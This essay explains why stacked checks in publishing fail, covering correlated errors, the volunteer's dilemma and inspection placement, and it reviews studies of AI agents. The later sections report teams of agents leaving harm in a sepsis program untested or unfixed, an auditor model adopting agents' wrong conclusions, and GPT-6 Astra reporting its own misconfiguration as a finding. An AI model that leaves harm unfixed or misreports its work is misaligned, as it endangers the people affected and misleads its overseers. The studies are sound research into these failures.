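Let d be the share of errors that one check catches, and n the number of checks. Each check misses a share 1 − d. Suppose the checks are independent, so that knowing one checker missed an error tells you nothing about whether the next will. The share of errors that gets past all n checks is then

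(1 − d)^n

Cymek illustrates this with people who each catch 70% of errors. One person would miss 30% of the errors, two together would miss 9%, three would miss 2.7% and four would miss 0.8%.

Cymek points out that people who check in turn are rarely independent, but the pairs in the blind experiment with simulated mammograms nearly were. They found 71% of the targets. Based on the inspectors' individual scores, they would have found 73% if their misses had been independent. However, those targets were visible on the screen, whereas a checker can't discover that a book title is invented by looking harder at the page.

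### When everyone misses the same errors

Suppose a fifth of the errors in a contractor's drafts are, like an invented title, invisible to anyone who only reads the text.

Let each reading still catch 70% of all errors. It must then catch 87.5% of the visible ones, because 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. The share left after n readings is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^n

| Checks | Errors left if checks are independent | Errors left if a fifth are invisible to readers |
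|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

A publisher that tested its editors one at a time could not tell which column applies to it, since each editor catches 70% of errors in both columns. It would have to compare which errors two editors missed.

If the fourth person verifies the claims instead of rereading the page, and catches 70% of the remaining errors, only about 6% of the original errors are left.

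Even a visible fabrication can survive several reviewers because none of them reads that part closely. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* describes an accepted conference paper that listed the author of a cited work as "Firstname Lastname", a placeholder that anyone reading the reference list could have seen.

Different checks can also miss the same errors. Of the 100 false citations, 29 had a secondary problem: a valid link or identifier that belonged to another paper. A checker who only confirmed that the link worked would have been reassured. Another false citation had already appeared in an early version of a different paper, so a search for its title could have seemed to confirm it.

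### Nine AI judges, about two votes

Researchers can measure shared mistakes fairly precisely in AI models, because many models can judge the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

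Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine models should have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges:

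n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In this test ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not have raised that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. For the imaginary readers in the table above, ρ is 0.58, so four of them are equivalent to about 1.5 independent readers.

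This number describes how much information a panel's votes contain. It doesn't measure what share of errors will get through a publisher's checks. Panels usually decide by majority, whereas a single stage in a pipeline can cut a claim that everyone else accepted. The 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong are probably more useful to a publisher.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google models did. So a syndicator that asks one company's chatbot to review a draft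 from another's can't assume that the check is independent.

The leading models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of smaller models that anyone can download. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3%. Checkers that make different mistakes from the others are less useful if they make too many mistakes.

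Averages can also hide a valuable check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the effective number of judges isn't designed to detect a check that helps only with a small, identifiable group of questions. For example, an editor needs a library catalogue to check the book list in a summer supplement, even though it won't help with most of the supplement's sentences.

### When is a check worth doing?

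So far every stage has done its check. Whether it should depends partly on what it thinks others have done. Let

- c be the cost of a check;
- e be the share of raw drafts that contain an error;
- b be the chance, in this stage's view, that an earlier stage has already removed the error;
- L be the loss to this stage if the error gets out.

A stage that weighs only its own costs, and expects no later check, will check if

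c < e · (1 − b) · d · L

Suppose e = 0.1, d = 0.7, L = 1,000 and c = 20. If nobody has checked before, b = 0 and the check is worth 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 70, well above c. If the stage is 90% sure that somebody has removed any error, b = 0.9 and the check is worth only 7. The stage stops checking once b passes about 0.71.

If every stage believes there is a 0.9 chance that another stage will catch an error, nobody checks. One draft in ten then goes out with an error, and each stage that bears the full loss has an expected loss of 100 per draft. Spending 20 on a check would have cut that loss to 30.

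The next table adds up the costs for a single publisher that pays for all the checks and bears the whole loss.

| Checks | Cost of checking | Total cost if checks are independent | Total cost if a fifth of errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 49 | 61.3 |
| 3 | 60 | 62.7 | 80.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 80.8 | 100.0 |

Counting the cost of missed errors, two independent checks are very slightly cheaper than one. If the checkers share a blind spot, one check is best, and four cost as much as none. A publisher that adds another round of reading after a scandal may get almost no benefit for its money.

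The inequality also helps to distinguish diffusion of responsibility from a plain lack of incentive. A contractor who would lose only 200 if the error came out gains 14 from a check that costs 20, even when b = 0, so learning that nobody else will check gives this contractor no reason to do it. The same information would change the behaviour of a syndicator with 1,000 at stake.

The first person to handle a model's draft ought to set b at zero, since nobody has checked anything yet, but they may not do so if they think the chatbot has looked things up.

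### If one volunteer is enough

The inequality takes each stage's belief as given. In a game called the volunteer's dilemma, the beliefs have to match what people do. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) connects this game with Darley and Latané's work on diffusion of responsibility.

Suppose n editors all know that a page contains an error, and any one of them can fix it but loses c by doing so. If nobody fixes it, each of them loses L, which is more than c. They decide at the same time and can't talk to one another.

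Let q be the chance that any one editor does nothing. An editor who does nothing loses L only if the other n − 1 do nothing too, so the expected loss is L · q^(n − 1). An editor who acts pays c for certain. If acting were the better choice, everyone would act, and then each could safely leave it to the others. If doing nothing were better, nobody would act, and then each would have reason to step in. When all the editors behave alike, the only stable value of q is the one that makes the two choices equally good:

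c = L · q^(n − 1), so q = (c/L)^(1/(n − 1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/L)^(n/(n − 1)). With c/L = 0.2, this gives:

| Editors | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

In this model, adding people who could fix an error makes the error more likely to survive. The editors also save nothing by sharing the job. If L is 1,000 and c is 200, each of four editors has an expected loss of 200, the same as if each had fixed the error, for a total of 800. If they had agreed beforehand which of them would fix the error, the total would have been 200. That arrangement is also stable, because the chosen editor would be worse off not acting and the others would gain nothing by joining in.

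Laboratory experiments support only part of this theory. In Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer at all, but in the experiment this happened less often.

In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people each decided once whether to volunteer. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. In groups of 15 where it cost €5, about 5% of people were expected to volunteer, but 20% did. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, although only four groups were larger than 15. Only 67% of three-person groups had a volunteer when volunteering cost €5, and 41% when it cost €8.

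A crowd may therefore be safer than the theory suggests, but a publishing pipeline often has only three or four stages, and the groups that failed had three members. Checking a page is probably a smaller burden, relative to the loss it prevents, than volunteering was in this experiment, so those failure rates don't apply directly to pipelines.

People also differ in what they want. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus and let them give up some of it to help the member without a bonus. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, about 22% of people wanted to be the one who helped. Another 38% were "last-resort" types, who would help if nobody else did but preferred to leave it to someone else. About 21% wouldn't help even if they were the only person who could, and the rest didn't fit any type. A few editors of the first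 type can keep a newsroom safe without any rule. The last-resort editors are the ones whose checking depends on what they believe about their colleagues.

### Why it matters that the last stage knows

A last-resort editor who knows that nobody has checked a page and nobody else will can't leave the check to someone else. This makes b zero in the inequality and n one in the volunteer's dilemma, where the editor checks the page whenever the loss would outweigh the effort of checking. In the bonus experiment, 79% of people volunteered to give up $1 when they were the only possible helper, compared with about 67% when there were seven.

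Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) found a similar effect in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They offered people money to agree to the killing of mice. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, where one agreement was enough to kill eight mice. Significantly more people agreed in the groups, where their own refusal was less likely to save any mice.

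Coming last isn't enough without that knowledge. The Chicago Sun-Times was the last stage before readers, but its circulation department believed King Features had an editorial process, so its b was high. In *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho* (Bergstrom, 2017), travellers come one by one across a person in trouble, and each decides whether to stop. A traveller who finds the victim still lying in the road has good evidence that nobody has helped, but an editor can't tell from an invented book title whether anyone has looked it up.

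Knowing that nothing has been checked gives the last stage a stronger reason to act, but it doesn't free the others of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men that must present a couple in matching colours. If the woman chooses her costume last and can see what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them. Neither man could have guaranteed a match, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. But Jiang and Naumov add that putting people in order can't remove an existing overlap in responsibility. The contractor could have cut the invented book whatever anyone else did, and admitting to having checked nothing doesn't change that.

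A dependable last stage also has a drawback. If the people running the earlier stages know that it will check any page they say they haven't checked, they can each save money by skipping the check, saying so, and passing the page on. The page still gets checked, but always at the stage furthest from the person who wrote it, and when a page is syndicated, each subscriber is a separate last stage.

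### One early check or forty late ones

Factories had to decide where to check work long before publishers used language models. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, studied where to inspect on a production line and how much to inspect at each point. They showed that an "extreme-point solution" gives the lowest total of inspection and scrap costs. Trippi (1968), in an MIT thesis titled *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, explains that this means inspecting either everything or nothing at each possible inspection point.

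Inspecting either every item or none is best here because costs rise in proportion to the number of items. If inspecting one more item costs 20 and saves 70, inspecting the next one does too, so there is no reason to stop halfway. Under these assumptions, a light inspection at every stage is a poor use of money. The model treats defect rates as known, so this result doesn't rule out sampling by a publisher that wants to learn how reliable a new contractor is.

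Trippi worked through a line with 48 stages. At each stage, 2% of items acquired a defect that nobody could repair, and 5% acquired a repairable one. Every defective item that left the factory cost $20. For a batch of 1,000 items, the total costs were:

| Inspection points | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $19,386 |
| 1 (at the end) | $4,548 |
| 2 | $3,775 |
| 4 (the best number) | $3,580 |
| 10 | $3,740 |

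A single inspection at the end achieved 94% of the possible saving. The positions of the other inspections hardly mattered, because four ways of placing six inspection points gave totals within 0.1% of one another. But when Trippi made the later stages of production more expensive, the best number of inspection points rose from four to 18, since the factory lost more by continuing to work on defective items.

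Trippi assumes that inspectors never miss anything, so each one looks only for defects that have arisen since the previous inspection. Editors do miss things, but it still makes sense to concentrate a later check on whatever has changed, for example after an author has used a chatbot to polish a chapter. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allow for imperfect inspectors. The best policy at each stage is then usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but they found exceptions.

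Some defects are also much easier to find early. Trippi gives the example of an assembly that workers can test only until someone puts on its outer casing. Similarly, a contractor knows which website a quotation came from, but a newspaper that receives the finished page may have no way to find out.

Syndication is another reason to check early, because many newspapers print the same page. Suppose 40 newspapers buy a page, and each loses 1,000 if it prints an error. The other numbers are the same as before.

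| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Newspapers' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Each newspaper checks once | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| The syndicator checks once | 20 | 1,200 | 1,220 |
| The syndicator arranges two independent checks | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The advantage is even greater for verification, which takes more time than reading. After the syndicator's first check, the remaining errors cost each newspaper an expected 30. Verification that catches 70% of them would be worth 21 to one newspaper and 840 to all 40 together. If it costs 250, no newspaper has reason to do it alone, but the group would gain if the syndicator did it once. If most of the loss falls on its customers, the syndicator may have no reason to do it either, so a contract or rule would have to give it one.

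The one advantage of late checks is that when 40 newspapers check independently, at least one is almost certain to notice an error. About 28 catch it and 12 print it, whereas all 40 print an error that a single early check misses. The average number of false copies is the same under both arrangements. But if the first newspaper to find the error told the syndicator before the others went to press, late checks could prevent far more errors than the early one.

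This depends on newspapers warning one another in time, which editors who had spotted false freelancers did not always do. It also depends on the checks being independent, because if all 40 newspapers only read the page, they will all print the invented book.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas treat the error rate in raw drafts as fixed, but people may take more risks once they know there is another check. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards can make a facility less secure in this way and in two others: a single failure can affect several guards at once, and guards can leave the work to one another. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

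In the publishing example, a second independent check cuts the share of texts that go out with an error from 3% to 0.9%. Switching to cheaper contractors would cancel out the whole benefit only if about 33% of their drafts contained an error, instead of 10%.

The models also leave out the harm a check can do. An editor may cut a true quotation because the speaker doesn't answer the phone, or introduce a mistake while correcting another. And the formulas use a single value for L, even though a false accusation of plagiarism can cost a publisher far more than a reference to a nonexistent novel. So it may make sense to check accusations several times and kite-flying tips once.

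Publishers rarely know e or d, which is the hardest practical problem. Trippi expected factories to have the same difficulty unless they had kept records of repairs. He warned that a study to collect the figures might not solve it, because attention to the production line could distort the data.

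## Do AI agents leave the checking to one another?

Researchers can repeat the same task with different numbers of AI *agents* to see who checks what, which a publisher can't do with its editors. Agents are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a file system. In one 2026 experiment, teams of agents often made less safe choices than one agent working alone, partly because they were less likely to test their joint work and fix it. In another, an AI auditor mostly repeated the conclusions of the agents whose work it was auditing.

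### One manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues had agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a coder agent. The coders shared a folder but couldn't message one another, and the manager could read the files but not change them. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

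Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

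A lower score isn't necessarily a mistake, since a program that discharges more patients also saves money. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard because it shows how the model balances the two goals when given the whole problem. A team could depart from that balance without any agent deciding to.

### Did anyone run the finished program?

To find out what the agents had done, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. For each run, it recorded whether any agent had done three things:

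- **Test:** run the complete program on the synthetic patient records that came with the task and look at the results. Reading another agent's report did not count.
- **Discover:** see actual harm in those results, such as a large number of missed cases.
- **Fix:** try to correct the harm, either by changing the code or by asking another agent to change it.

An agent that noticed harm but didn't fix it might say that fixing it was someone else's job, argue that it didn't need fixing, or finish its task without mentioning it.

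With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. A run was counted as doing each of these things if any agent in it did, so a team of nine had nine chances but still did worse.

The researchers then used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the safety gap these three behaviours could explain. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24.1 points higher than teams. The gap was 18.4 points among runs that matched on whether anyone had tested the program, 16.8 when they also matched on whether anyone had discovered harm, and 3.9 when they also matched on whether anyone had tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1, or 84%, of the gap.

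This doesn't prove that they caused 84% of it. The researchers randomly assigned runs to arrangements, but they couldn't randomly assign whether an agent noticed harm or cared about it. An agent that attempted a fix may have been more cautious from the start. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final score, which might have biased its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

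Whether this counts as diffusion of responsibility is also debatable. A coder that leaves another coder's module alone may just be following instructions, and an agent that goes beyond its task can cause harm too. Srinivasan and colleagues use the term when agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. The formal definition in Naumov and Tao instead depends only on what each agent could have prevented, and neither definition requires an agent to feel anything.

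### Why review didn't help and a safety lead did

Peer review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. A coder couldn't finish a module until the reviewer had approved it. Instructing reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close the gap either.

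The experiment doesn't show why. The reviewers probably didn't lack the ability, because they ran on the same model as the single agent that did well. A better guess is that they approved individual modules, and the harm became visible only when somebody ran the complete program. When a reviewer checked one of the first modules, some of the others may not have existed yet. Similarly, a copy editor, a designer and a lawyer can each approve their part of a summer supplement without anyone looking up the books.

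Making every coder responsible did not reliably work either. In this version, each coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and had instructions to fix any problem it saw, from any module. In another version, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, and the results were similarly poor.

A *designated safety lead* did help. The manager made one coder responsible for ensuring that the finished program met the safety goal, with permission to change any file. This worked on three of the five models but was less dependable on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Srinivasan and colleagues think agents need to know the goal for the whole system and have the authority to pursue it. But the coders also had that knowledge and permission when all of them were responsible, so it probably also matters that the job belonged to one agent. Similarly, the editors in the volunteer's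 dilemma do better if they agree beforehand who will act.

The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On its own, the specification helped modestly and inconsistently. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, and the three behaviours explain only 6% of its benefit, compared with 76% of the benefit of the safety lead. The specification seems instead to have made coders more cautious within their own modules.

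The lead and the document may therefore work well together because they do different things. Only this combination reliably brought teams back up to single-agent performance on the sepsis task, and it also performed well in the worst tenth of runs.

### A weaker result with news articles

For the second task, the agents built a program that chose 50 of 90 news articles to recommend. Half of the 90 were misinformation. The program was supposed to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and attract at least five million views. This was also impossible, because only 45 articles were genuine and the false ones tended to be more popular. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

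Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest here, at 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A publisher therefore can't judge how a team of agents will behave from how well one agent does, or from how a team did on another task.

The next table gives the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

| Change to the team | Sepsis task | News task |
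|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the news task, the safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the safety lead and the document together closed about two thirds of the gap. Testing, discovering and fixing explained only 16% of the difference between single agents and teams, and this was not statistically significant. One reason is that agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in only about 7% of runs (and in none with Mythos Preview), compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

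Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for harmless projects and others for projects such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than single agents, as scored by another Claude model. Adding an independent ethics lead to the team raised its scores above the single agent's. The gap between single agents and teams was smaller for most of the other models.

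The case for naming a lead is therefore strong on one task and weak on another. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the paper's authors work. Other developers' models might behave differently. None of the tasks required an agent to check whether a quotation was real.

### An auditor that repeats what it reads

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, studied a simulated supply chain that is closer to a publishing pipeline. Six agents handled six steps in turn, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan planted a fault in the paperwork at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Each agent then filed a report and could flag a problem.

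The agents' instructions described flagging problems either as each agent's own duty or as one they all shared. The steps belonged to one, three or six companies. Before collecting the data, Arslan registered a prediction that the shared wording would do more damage as the number of companies grew. After 345,600 requests to each of two models, the prediction had failed. The estimated effects were 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, neither distinguishable from zero. (Arslan calls this a test of chain length, but there were always six steps.)

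A separate model, acting as auditor, then tried to find the step where the fault had entered. When the agents were GPT-4.1 Mini, none of them named the right step in 59.5% of cases. In those cases, the auditor found the right step 4.1% of the time when it read the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time when it read the original paperwork instead.

Random guessing among the five steps would have been right 20% of the time. The auditor did worse than chance because it nearly always picked a step that one of the agents had suggested.

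To test this, Arslan deleted one clause from each report, the one that named the suspected step, and left the agents' observations in place.

| Agents | Had any agent named the right step? | Auditor correct with the clause | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

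Deleting the agents' conclusions helped a great deal when they were wrong, but it also threw away useful information when they were right. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the gain was about 41 points and the cost about 15. If p is the share of cases in which no agent names the right step, deletion raises accuracy when

41.2 · p > 14.7 · (1 − p)

which means that p must be above roughly 26%. The corresponding threshold for Claude Haiku 4.5 is about 25%. Its agents failed to name the right step in about 27% of cases, so the gain and the cost nearly cancelled out, and the auditor's overall accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-4.1 Mini it rose from 26.0% to 35.5%.

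More capable auditors had the same weakness. When the GPT-4.1 Mini agents were wrong, GPT-5 found the right step in 5.0% of cases if it could see their conclusions and 28.1% if it couldn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 13.5% and 52.5%. In a second simulation, about software delivery, deleting the conclusions brought even larger gains and no clear drawback, perhaps because the remaining records contained enough evidence to locate the fault. The deletion experiment began as an exploratory analysis, but these repetitions suggest that its result probably wasn't due to chance.

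The auditor was also poor at rejecting false alarms. In cases with no fault, it never accused anyone if all the agents had stayed silent. But it named an innocent party 34.4% of the time when a GPT-4.1 Mini agent had raised a false alarm, and 62.6% of the time when a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent had.

The result applies fairly directly to verification records. "Quotation confirmed" is a conclusion, while "compared with the recording at 12 minutes" shows the next checker where to look. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields. A publisher, for example, could then hide the conclusions from an auditor, as a machine version of the blind second check, and still show them to people who find them useful.

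Other research finds that agents are drawn toward one another's answers. Arslan cites a study by Hao and colleagues of debates between models, in which 57% to 77% of cases of strict conformity were changes from a right answer to a wrong one. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) proposes that an agent's independent reasoning decays exponentially under social pressure from its peers. Despite the paper's title, this describes conformity more than leaving a check to someone else, because a conforming agent may look at the evidence and still disregard it.

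### How both papers can be right

One paper attributes much of a safety gap to diffusion of responsibility, while the other tested a prediction about shared responsibility and found no evidence for it. These results don't conflict, because the two papers tested different things.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared an agent that had the whole job with agents that each had a piece of it. Arslan didn't run a single-agent version. All of Arslan's teams had six agents, and the experiment varied only the instructions about duty and the number of companies involved. Changing a paragraph of instructions is a much smaller intervention than dividing a job into eight parts.

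The failed prediction also required the damage from shared wording to grow with the number of companies, so the test would miss damage that was the same with one company as with six. That may have happened. In an exploratory analysis, Arslan measured how well agents told faulty cases from clean ones by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. Scores were higher with individual wording than with shared wording, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the difference was about the same with one, three and six companies.

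This is weak support for diffusion. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the advantage was clear only with the most emphatic of three wordings. But it fits a result from Srinivasan and colleagues, who found that telling every coder it was personally responsible did not reliably help either. In both papers, instructions about responsibility seem to have mattered less than the material each agent had available. The safety lead had the whole program to test, and the auditor did far better with the original paperwork than with the reports.

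The models also differed. Arslan's agents ran on small models, and on the sepsis task the less capable models had the smallest gaps. That could be part of the explanation, although capability made no consistent difference across Srinivasan and colleagues' tasks.

### Looking up references by machine

AI agents can miss a check because each leaves it to another, but they are well suited to dull checks that people skip, such as looking up every reference in a long paper. ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences, used automated reference checks in 2026 and sent suspicious references to human reviewers, according to *CiteAnchor* (2026).

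A language model that checks a reference from memory can invent its answer, just as it can invent a reference. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a safer design. A model splits each reference into title, authors, journal and year. The program then searches an index of more than 200 million papers for the closest matches and compares each field, so the evidence comes from the index rather than the model's memory.

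Mistakes can still enter at each step. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on documents containing invented references. The tools often gave useful early warnings, but they sometimes extracted references incorrectly, relied on databases with missing papers or incomplete details, and gave inconsistent results. A real but obscure book could look invented because no database lists it.

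False alarms can easily outnumber real fabrications. *Hallucination Detector* gives figures from what seems to be Topaz and colleagues' audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which contained roughly 97 million references. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. At about 39 references per paper, 277 papers contain roughly 10,800 references. If a tool wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of genuine references, it would produce more than 100 false alarms for each paper with a fabrication. Reviewers who had already dismissed 90 false alarms might not look closely at the next flag. *CiteAnchor* therefore argues that a tool should explain each flag and supply the records behind it.

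The number of fabricated references found also depends on how fabrication is defined. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked suspicious references by hand and found nonexistent works cited in about 300 papers from computational linguistics conferences. If a reference resembled a real paper, the study counted it as fabricated only if at least two details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong. This rule protects authors who made an honest mistake, but it would also miss a reference with invented coauthors and the right title and journal, a common error in Topaz and colleagues' tests.

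Before these tools, the checking mostly fell to peer reviewers. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes this as a one-sided burden, because an author can generate invented references in seconds but a reviewer has to look up each one.

Automation also changes the incentive to rely on someone else. In the earlier example, a stage that was 90% sure an error had already been removed valued an editor's check at 7 and wouldn't pay 20 for it. A lookup that caught only a fifth of the errors would be worth 2 to that stage, so the stage should run it if it cost 1. A stage can therefore have good reason to run cheap checks even when it trusts others far too much, provided that somebody reads the results.

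Even an accurate tool may check less than its user thinks. *CiteAudit* (2026) offers a standard test of how well tools detect references that don't exist or have the wrong details. A tool could do well on it without checking whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, explain this gap by distinguishing the claim from both what a tool examines and the verdict it returns. Suppose an editor wants to confirm that the historian Piet Maes recommends Joan Tarrant's 2019 book *The Herring Clerks*. An AI agent searches a catalogue for the title and reports a match. The verdict is correct, but the agent searched only for the title, so it didn't check the author, the date or Maes's recommendation.

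Eigner and colleagues, who write mainly about mathematics and statistics, propose changing one detail at a time and running the check again. For example, if an editor changes 2019 to 2009 in a sentence and the agent still approves it, the agent did not check the date. They also want people to settle the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an agent can't quietly replace a claim that is hard to check with an easier one.

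### Can one model check another's draft?

Asking a second model is easy, but agreement between models is weak evidence. Kohli found that models often make the same mistakes even when they work separately, as did Hossain and colleagues. In Arslan's experiment, the auditor came from a different developer than the agents, yet it adopted their errors because it read their conclusions. A publisher that switches to another company's model for its second check may face both problems. Eigner and colleagues add that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree about it, so their agreement can't show that either one checked what the author meant.

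Even the strongest models make mistakes in research work and may not notice them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra mistakenly set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who saw only the report would have had no reason to suspect the limit.

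These are broad tests of research work, not of fact-checking. Models can be reliable at narrower jobs. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

### AI copy in newsrooms

Newsrooms have mostly used AI to write or process copy and asked people to check it. In one trial, The Daily Beast, an American news site, used AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite guardrails. In its policy, the site promises to rigorously fact-check anything made with AI and requires journalists to take part at every step. The site has also used AI to help with checking. According to Press Gazette, its president, Keith Bonnici, described tools for research and fact-checking in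 March 2026, though he said AI mainly helped with production.

One error is not enough to judge the trial, since people also make mistakes in short summaries. A fair comparison would need the error rate in summaries that journalists wrote themselves.

An error at McClatchy, an American newspaper company, is more surprising. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that an AI system produced an article from a story by the company's journalists. Under company policy, those journalists reviewed the new version before publication, but they missed a mistake in it. They had done the original reporting, so they were about as well placed as anyone to notice it. A McClatchy executive said afterwards that they had "confirmed it was factual".

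CJR suggests that the system gave reporters the extra job of looking for errors they would never have made themselves. Their familiarity with the stories may have made this harder, because a reporter who knows what a story said can easily read the correct version into a sentence that has changed. The company removed the line without publishing a correction, an apparent breach of its policy, according to CJR.

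The Plain Dealer and its website, Cleveland.com, assigned the work differently. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a job that their editor, Chris Quinn, advertised in October 2025 for someone to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them. Quinn filled the post in January 2026. This makes it clear who does the checking, but the checker wasn't at the event and depends on the reporter's notes. If the notes are incomplete, the chatbot may fill a gap with something plausible that only the reporter would recognize as invented.

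### Which claims still need a witness

An AI checking stage is likely to be most useful where someone other than the writer has already made a record. The sentence about Maes contains several claims, and AI can verify some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Best evidence | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| *The Herring Clerks* exists | A library catalogue | Look it up, and flag it if there is no match |
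| Tarrant wrote it, and it came out in 2019 | The catalogue entry | Compare the author and date |
| Piet Maes is a historian | A university's own records | Find a staff page, though a web profile may be fake |
| Maes said these words in a published interview | The interview | Compare the quotation word for word |
| Maes said these words to the contractor by phone | A recording, or Maes | Transcribe the recording if there is one |

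Software can check some quotations but not others. If a speech has a video or transcript, as Pierre Poilievre's does, software can search for the exact words, as long as it searches the original and not an AI tool's summary. Research on tools that do this for news articles is much harder to find than research on reference checkers, perhaps because interviews lack the large public indexes that scientific papers have.

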